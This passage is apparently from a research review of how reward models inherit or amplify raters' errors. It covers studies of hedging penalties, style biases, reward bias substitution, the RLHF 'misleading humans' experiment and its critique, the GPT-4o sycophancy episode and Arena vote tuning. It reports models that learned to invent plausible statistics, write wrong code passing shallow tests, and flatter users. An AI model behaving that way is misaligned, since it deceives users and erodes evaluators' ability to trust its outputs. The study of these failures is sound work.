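More recent work has not settled the matter. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels usually perform worse than those trained on true ones, but reports nearly closing the gap by learning when to trust the weak supervisor. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can greatly harm a student's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data.

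### Five testable predictions

If reward models mostly reproduce their raters' shared errors, the following predictions should hold. Weak-to-strong generalisation predicts exceptions, especially to the first two and for large reward models.

1. On questions where most lay raters choose a confident wrong answer, a reward model trained on their choices will score it above the correct one. If the reward model usually scores the correct answer higher on those same questions, it has generalised beyond its raters.

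2. More labels from the same kind of rater will not remove the wrong answer's lead, even if they make the labels more accurate overall. Replacing some of them with expert labels on the same pairs will shrink or reverse it.

3. Raising β or N will make confident errors more common on questions where they tend to have the highest scores, and rarer where correct answers do. Average scores may be a poor guide under strong optimisation.

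4. Accuracy on held-out crowd labels will not reveal the problem, and may be slightly higher for the reward model that has learned the shared error. A test with independently verified answers will show the difference.

5. The effect will be smaller where raters can see the error, for example by running the code, because fewer of them will choose the wrong answer. It will also be smaller where the chatbot rarely makes confident errors, although strong optimisation could still multiply a rare error several times.

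## Tests of existing reward models for the same preferences

Public reward models tend to score direct answers well above hedged ones, even when the direct answer is wrong. But the models with the strongest tendency were trained mostly on labels from other AI models, so lay raters cannot be the only direct source of this tendency.

Earlier research found these preferences mainly in people. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, both crowdworkers and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a convincing defence of a false belief over a correct reply. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the human choices in training datasets and found that annotators were biased against text expressing uncertainty. Leng and colleagues tested reward models by adding confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers. Fein and colleagues cite that work as evidence that reward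 models commonly penalise uncertainty, and set out to see whether newer ones still do.

### Direct and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

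The researchers took questions from four test sets covering mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. They worded each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The percentages in the table are averages over the four test sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer scored above direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
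|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B (leaderboard leader) | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged, the reverse of what a competent judge would do. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and test set was AllenAI's model on general-knowledge questions, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

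Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, from about 66% to 44%. The models did worse than chance at choosing between a hedged right answer and a direct wrong one, which is the choice between the two C++ repairs in the first section.

The models scored hedged answers lower almost regardless of whether they could recognise the right answer. On the academic questions, the leading Skywork model scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could recognise the answer as right, and 98.6% of the time when it could not.

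In a second test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. A well-calibrated reward model would score the "high" version best only when it had picked the right answer. The correlation between scoring "high" best and picking the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and zero for DeBERTa.

The test used one hedge and very short answers, so hedging may matter less in a full reply than the results suggest. The hedge also adds words, and a reward model that penalizes length would score it lower for that reason. DeBERTa, which favors longer answers, lost the least accuracy, but it was right only about half the time without the hedge, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

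Nobody appears to have shown the same pairs to lay raters. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedged medical answers, people were only slightly less willing to use an AI that hedged. Reward models may therefore penalize hedging much more than people do, although the two studies addressed different questions.

### Removing the penalty for hedging

Fein and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the penalty without retraining. Before its final layer computes a score, a reward model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over hedged examples, did the same for direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, this gave a direction p that represents hedging. They then replaced h with

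h − α(p · h)p

before computing the score. At α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

The correction reduced the average accuracy lost to hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. The corrected models generally favoured direct answers when they could recognise the right one and hedged answers when they could not. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The correction therefore does little harm, but developers also cannot use the benchmark to tell whether a reward model has this bias.

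For the added confidence labels, the best value of α depended on the model. Full correction raised one Skywork model's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered the leading model's from 0.35 to 0.13. In the leading model, the directions that represented confidence evidently also contained information about which answers were right.

The method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement tended to make the models less willing to agree even with users who were right.

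The method also leaves a bias for or against particular language models' writing. Rewards rose or fell slightly with how typical a text was of one language model compared with others. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn this bias from preference data full of AI-written answers, in which case it could arise even if no rater cared which model wrote an answer.

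### Length, jargon and vagueness

DeBERTa and the newer models treated length in opposite ways. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. When the right solution had its usual length of about 171 words, DeBERTa chose it 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When another model had padded the right solution to about 477 words, DeBERTa chose it 83.7% of the time.

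All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% for AllenAI's model and from 75.2% to 67.7% for the leading Skywork model. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting for the old preference for length.

The newer models do not penalise length in every setting, however. On the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though longer answers may have been better there. The padded solutions could also have contained new mistakes, which might have lowered their scores.

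In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more like a list, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The judges were online workers, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers did the judging because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

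Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People slightly disliked these features overall, while the reward model tended to select answers that had them. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this comparison ignores the correlations' opposite signs.

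The gap between the reward models and people varied widely by feature, which the averages don't show. The four reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the more technical one 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. But they chose answers with lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers somewhat less often.

On the technical pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Two unrelated sets of choices with the same averages would disagree about 49% of the time, so the models' choices seem not to have helped predict which technical answers people would accept.

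Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the human judgments. The published agreement rate for length is 71.9%, with a 2–1 split counted as two-thirds. This implies that all three workers agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. But noise would only pull the human correlation towards zero, so it does not explain why the two correlations have opposite signs.

If the reward models did not learn to prefer long and vague answers from raters, they may have acquired the preference during training. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for it in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the models. The training label favoured the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. A model could learn both preferences from these labels. But the labels were only about as weakly related to length, vagueness and flattery as the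 new human judgments were. The reward models still favoured longer answers and chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time.

This suggests, but does not prove, that training can turn a weak pattern in the labels into a stronger preference, because features occur together in real answers. For example, a reward model may have learned to reward completeness, and then treated length as completeness when GPT-4o added words without adding content. The underlying language model may also have had its own tendencies before preference training.

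None of these pairs contrasted a right answer with a wrong one, and none varied confidence. The study is evidence about where reward models' stylistic preferences come from, but not about whether the models make the same factual errors as lay raters.

### Who labelled the training data

All four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models learned from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, this dataset combines several smaller ones, some labelled by people and some by language models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human preferences. Differences between AI labellers and people could therefore explain part of the gap between the reward models and the online workers.

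The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested are a later generation and depended even more on AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preference data from more than 40 public sources and had human annotators check a small part of it. The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, which gave them much more help than an ordinary lay rater has. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. Finally, language models and reward models selected and relabelled tens of millions of pairs with no further human input, leaving 26 million for training.

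DeBERTa is probably the closest of the five to a reward model trained on crowd labels. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) lists four training datasets for what appears to be the same model, including HH-RLHF, an early collection that Anthropic made with crowdworkers. It is unclear who labelled the data for AllenAI's model.

The reward models trained mostly on AI labels penalised hedged wrong answers the most, and the one probably trained most on crowdworkers' labels penalised them the least. So a reward model can have a strong bias against hedging without being trained mainly on crowd labels. The models also differ in age, size and accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that AI labels cause the bias.

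Lay preferences could still have influenced the Skywork models indirectly. Developers had trained many of the AI labellers on human preferences, and those labellers may have passed on a bias against hedging learned from people. A test of the finished reward model cannot show whether its bias came from people in this way or arose in training.

AI labellers may also share errors. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, a popular labeller, tends to prefer its own answers. Gehrmann asked two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. The models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed 73% of the time. Gehrmann suggests that the models were relying on similar features of the text. If so, features that mislead one model will often mislead the other.

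Gehrmann also writes that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels can improve them further. This supports the more optimistic prediction that a reward model can learn to do better than the people who labelled its data. It also makes a bias in a current reward model weak evidence of what a crowd would choose.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

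Developers who find a bias usually try to remove it, and this can make a different one worse. Lamparth and Fein, who led the work on hedging, describe the problem with three colleagues in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, with the leading Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They tried penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (down from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that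 and length would have thought the correction worked.

The researchers explain that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that the reward model already favours answers without it. They call this *reward bias substitution*, because training stops exploiting one bias and exploits a related one instead. But stated confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, so the small chatbot may have become overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often when it had to be brief.

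The leading Skywork model strongly favours direct wording, but training on its unmodified scores, without a length penalty, did not change the chatbot's stated confidence or trivia accuracy. A bias that is obvious in a test of paired answers does not always change the chatbot much. Hedging in ordinary replies may still have changed, since it is different from the confidence a chatbot reports as a number.

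*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no benchmark with a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four chatbots that start from different points and train on the same corrected reward. The benchmark results are identical in all four cases because the reward model and the benchmark are the same. But one chatbot improves without acquiring a new bias, another improves but acquires one, a third acquires one without improving, and the last gets worse because the correction removed something useful. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train a chatbot on the corrected reward, or select answers with it, and then measure several features of the results.

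Of 30 published methods for correcting such biases, none reported all the measurements this would require, and none measured how confident the chatbot's answers were after training or selection. The researchers also used best-of-N to retest the length correction proposed by Fein and colleagues. Results improved with four of the five reward models.

Other biases may be connected in the same way. Among more than 14,000 AI replies to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the question and the model. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although it did not significantly increase agreement with users in the training runs.

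In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) present a method that estimates which features most affect a reward model's scores on a new dataset and can correct for several at once. They tested five reward models on pairs from Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, using only pairs that involve a conflict over style. Before correction, the models picked the voters' favourite 20% to 51% of the time. Correcting for several features raised this by an average of 18 percentage points.

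The low starting scores do not necessarily mean that the reward models gave more weight to style than the voters did. If the pairs are exceptions in which voters rejected the style they usually prefer, a reward model that had learned that preference would also get them wrong. The researchers then used a corrected reward model to select answers and to train chatbots. Another AI model rated the resulting answers as less needlessly long and less sycophantic, with similar quality. These measures would not reveal a shift towards overconfidence.

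### The missing comparison between lay and expert labels

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same reward model on the same pairs of answers, one with lay labels and the other with expert labels. Experts who had labelled none of the training data would then judge which copy scored new answers better. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 dataset has much of what is needed to compare reward models trained on specialists' labels with those trained on generalists' labels. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled about 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, and experience as software engineers to judge code. General questions had no such requirement. But specialists and generalists labelled different questions, so the comparison would mix up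 the effect of expertise with the effect of the subject. Having generalists relabel the science and code pairs would solve this.

Presentation may also have influenced the specialists' labels. The instructions asked the software engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed accepted style, as well as the usual criteria. That is reasonable advice, but a reward model trained on these labels could still learn to give high scores to well-presented code that is wrong.

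Agreement between annotators was almost identical for general questions (0.896), science (0.894) and code (0.897). These figures are weak evidence about expertise, because Wang and colleagues first kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Such filtering can remove a correct minority, as the previous section explained.

*ProMedical* (2026) provides medical preference labels from a panel of ten physicians with at least five years of clinical practice, and a senior physician settles disagreements. Lay labels for the same answers would allow the comparison in medicine too.

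Three related experiments suggest that the choice of labels would matter:

- For *TIGER* (2026), researchers trained separate copies of one reward model on different raters' opinions of research ideas. The copy trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 9 percentage points better than a copy trained on another AI model's ratings. Reward models can therefore learn differences between individual raters. Two PhD researchers also supplied ratings, but no lay people did.

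- *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares two copies of a chatbot rewarded for matching different answer labels to clinical questions. The copy trained on the benchmark's original labels agreed with physicians 38.4% of the time, and the copy trained on recalculated labels agreed 51.9% of the time. With only 50 test questions, the difference amounts to about seven answers. Both sets of labels gave answers to questions rather than people's preferences, so this is a test of label quality, not of lay against expert opinion.

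- *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) comes closest to a lay–expert comparison, though it did not involve a reward model. Crowdworkers and medical experts marked descriptions of treatments in the same research abstracts. A model trained on the experts' labels found such descriptions more accurately than one trained on the crowd's. Even crowd labels for all 5,000 abstracts gave worse results than expert labels for a fifth as many.

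### What the tests mean for the five predictions

The first prediction from reward-learning theory was that where most lay raters choose a confident wrong answer over the correct one, a reward model would also score it higher. Fein and colleagues found reward models that scored the confident wrong answer higher, but only after they had added hedges to the correct one. They did not have lay raters' choices on the same questions, so their tests do not show whether the models reproduced an error that lay raters make. Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models can differ from lay preferences in either direction.

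The 2019 study of medical abstracts is the only close evidence on whether expert labels would correct an error that more crowd labels cannot. It fits the prediction that they would, but it involved marking text, which is a different task from choosing between answers.

These tests give only indirect evidence on whether stronger optimisation makes confident errors more common. The runs without a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* are slight evidence against the idea that stronger optimisation raises stated confidence, at least in a small chatbot at one level of optimisation.

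The prediction that ordinary held-out tests miss the problem has the best support, since removing nearly all of the hedging penalty left accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged. But this support is by analogy, because RewardBench 2 is not a set of held-out crowd labels. Testing the last prediction requires comparing errors that raters could see with errors they could not, and none of the tests did this.

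## Training experiments and deployed systems that learned from approval

A biased reward model does harm only if training on it changes a chatbot's answers and people fail to notice the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions in the best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They report that after RLHF, raters with little time accepted many more of a model's wrong answers, though the model was no more accurate. But part of the training setup had serious faults that change what the result means.

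### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues trained a small model, based on Llama 2, to answer questions about texts averaging 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. They trained another small model to solve difficult programming problems in Python. Both tasks came with known solutions, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

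The researchers used three rewards as substitutes for human approval:

- For the reading questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments.
- In another version of the reading task, a general reward model learned from 38,716 users' votes on Arena.
- For programming, too few human verdicts existed to train a reward model. The reward was therefore whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

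The programming reward correlated 0.59 with people's later verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the text. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They had the skills to check an answer but not much time, so the study is more about hurried raters than lay ones.

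| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of all answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

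The models' correctness barely changed. The widely quoted increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are differences in percentage points between the figures in the last row, for the task-specific reward and for programming. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. (The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, so hesitation over a right answer became an error.)

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the increase. The programming result comes from ten raters and is only just significant (p = 0.049). Those raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) but still made more mistakes.

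Raters' comments suggest that the reading model learned to invent more plausible evidence. Before training, it often invented irrelevant evidence, or started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model's wrong programs became more tangled, so raters relied on tests instead of following the logic. One program passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

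Here errors stayed about as common as before but became harder to catch, whereas the prediction was that optimisation would make persuasive errors more common. If a developer collected the next round of labels from the same raters, those labels would contain more missed errors than the previous round.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

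### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this experiment but found odd results in the reading task, which they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had supplied already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

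The cause was in the training code, which cut off each story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and in 86–88% of cases it was not, so the model could do little but guess. The reward models could not correct it because their input contained the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Training could therefore reward an argument only for how right it sounded.

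Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

They ran one more version with the newer model but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose in this version either, so something else they had changed, such as the newer model or the reasoning step, must have removed that decline. In their summary, they attribute the decline entirely to the missing stories, which this result contradicts.

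Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase. They inspected the programming experiment but did not retrain that model. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and the 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read.

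The original authors replied that these limits were part of the design. They argued that real raters cannot check a long text in a few minutes and that popular training software often shortens its inputs. The first author added that the judges in the debate experiments had not seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other ways to establish the truth, and that the paper never mentions the limits.

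An appendix to the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, although that model received part of it, so a reader could hardly have spotted the problem. The paper's human study also weakens the authors' defence, because its raters, though hurried, could consult the text.

The human results are still valid measurements of how people judged these models. They show that a model trained with a reward model that cannot detect errors can learn arguments that mislead people as well as the reward model. A reward model trained on lay labels could also be unable to detect errors on questions that no rater can check. But the results do not show that RLHF teaches models to mislead people when the reward contains usable information about correctness, and the missing stories probably made the increases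 larger.

The corrected experiment does not show that the effect disappears. The model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those answers. The programming result is the least affected, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. However, the reward for programming came from two easy tests rather than human choices.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

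Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions and follow written instructions, whereas users rate answers in their own conversations, when they like and by their own standards. Users know better than an annotator what they wanted, but they also have more reason to enjoy being told they are right. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. They accept that deployed systems have learned to mislead people from user feedback, but doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how often systems learn this from annotators.

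In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes this behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

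OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and ratings and behaviour from a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' response despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

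The user trial measured approval, and the update had trained the model partly on approval, so the trial could not provide an independent check. A test on held-out crowd labels has the same limitation. The testers were useful because they applied a different standard, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

The episode is weaker evidence about confident errors. The testers were experts in model behaviour, not in the subjects that users asked about, and OpenAI did not report whether the update made more factual mistakes. It also published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so how much the signal contributed is an informed guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic AI as less useful, which suggests that how much users like agreement depends on the task or the kind of flattery.

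### How votes weigh style against accuracy

Voters on public sites write their own questions and receive no instructions, so they resemble users more than annotators. But like annotators, they compare two anonymous answers side by side. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the votes into a ranking of models.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) estimated how much of a model's score comes from presentation. It added differences between the competing answers in length, headings, bold text and lists to the scoring formula, so that each model's score reflected what those features did not explain. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjustment can remove credit that a model deserves, because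 a longer answer may contain better reasoning.

When Arena later added tone and emoji to the analysis, it found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

None of these adjustments measures accuracy. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) measured it in more than 115,000 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI judge score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and estimated how an average voter would choose between answers that differed in only one respect.

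| Difference between otherwise identical answers | Share of choices won |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| No tentative wording | about 52% |

The last figure follows from their published coefficient of −0.10 for tentative wording.

Accuracy had the largest effect on voters' choices, but mostly when an answer was badly wrong. A modest loss of accuracy mattered less than a moderate increase in length. By the same estimates, an answer that scored 7 for accuracy and was one standard deviation longer would beat a shorter, perfectly accurate one about 52% of the time. If the longer answer scored 3, it would win about 29% of the time.

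Voters disliked tentative wording only slightly, while Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize it heavily. The two studies used different answers, so they cannot be compared exactly, but the difference makes it less likely that the reward models' penalty simply reflects the preferences of people like these voters.

Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of voters gave accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, the data were equally consistent with 10% of voters mildly preferring less accurate answers. The AI judge's mistakes may explain part of both figures, because noisy accuracy scores would make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do. A second judge often disagreed with the first about answers in the middle of the scale.

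### Citations, charts and errors

An answer can also gain credibility from sources that do not support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. For a sample of roughly 800 conversations, an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

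Voters therefore seem to reward the presence of citations without checking them, much as Kim and colleagues' participants seldom opened the links in medical answers. The evidence is correlational, however, and answers with many citations may also cover more of the question. Voters' preference for longer answers was less than half as strong on simple factual questions as it was overall.

In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether people prefer wrong answers. Users of their site submitted data and chose between two AI-written reports on it. In 37 of 500 sampled comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, while the AI judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

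That is only 15 of 37 choices, a split that chance could easily produce. The AI judges had also decided which report was more correct, so they were likely to agree with that standard more than users did. The result suggests that good charts can cancel out the advantage of being correct, but it does not show that users prefer errors.

Checks of votes on other sites found fewer problems. Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers repeat 470 of the votes on their coding site, where voters can run the programs. The programmers agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). In a check of 133 votes on *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, 9.0% were incorrect and 73.7% were clearly reasonable. Both checks measured whether the votes were sensible overall, so they could miss an error that voters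 and experts share.

In July 2026, Arena reported that it had used AI search agents to check more than two million claims from its conversations. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true, and the models voters preferred were only slightly more accurate than others. This does not mean voters like falsehoods, since a model that makes more claims gives more information but has more chances to be wrong, and one that refuses to answer makes no false claims.

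### Llama 4 and tuning for votes

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far a developer can raise a model's votes by tuning it to win them. A version called Maverick placed second on Arena, then named LMArena. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it fell to fifth after the adjustment for style, and that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version". LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta had customised this version for human preference and should have made that clearer. The version that Meta released to the public placed 32nd when the site added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

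Developers can also select for votes without changing how they train. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena's overall ranking and 16 more on its ranking for images. A developer who tests many versions and promotes the one with the most votes is using best-of-N on whole models, with voters in place of a reward model. (In its reply, Arena disputes other findings in the paper, including a claimed gain that an AI judge measured instead of human voters.)

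None of these sources compares the accuracy of the two versions of Maverick, so the episode does not show that the experimental version made more mistakes. It is good evidence that tuning for approval can greatly increase approval, but the two versions may also have differed in ways other than style.

### How much training still depends on lay approval

Approval is only one of the signals developers use. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it first trains a model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and popular with users. OpenAI does not give the weight of each reward or say who judges correctness, and the mix may have changed since May 2025.

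Preference data has also moved away from ordinary crowd labels, towards AI labels like those behind the Skywork models and specialists' labels like those in HelpSteer3. The mix of labels used for the latest models is unknown, so it is unclear how much lay approval still influences them.

The influence of lay approval depends on how the reward signals are weighted as well as which ones are included. In the earlier example, lay raters prefer a wrong answer 60–40, which gives it a reward lead of 0.41. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers makes the right answer score higher. If the developer later doubles the weight of the lay signal, the wrong answer's lead grows to 0.81 and the same bonus no longer offsets it. OpenAI similarly explained that the main reward was still present in the GPT-4o update, but new signals had diluted it.

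Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%, which gives a sense of how strong a correction has to be. With those weights, the right answer in the 60–40 pair would win only if it won the factual comparison by more than 80–20. A single serious mistake among many true statements might not produce that margin, because Arena compares the average truth of all the claims in each answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the 25% as a balance, on the grounds that strict fact-checking can favour short answers that are accurate but not very useful.

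Written criteria and automatic checks also have gaps. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but none of its release tests measured whether the model followed them. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model with an automatic reward, and it learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. More thorough tests would have caught many of them. Sun and colleagues suggest combining users' votes with automated checks so that a reward model can learn about both usefulness and correctness.

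The predictions about shared errors should therefore matter least for mathematics and code with thorough tests, where a persuasive explanation cannot make a wrong result pass. They should matter more for advice in medicine, law and everyday life, especially when the error is an omission. For example, a system that checks each claim in the chatbot's legal advice about the fence might find nothing false and miss the omitted planning rule. Unless an expert or a written criterion identifies what is missing, the training signal still depends on whether the reader notices the omission.
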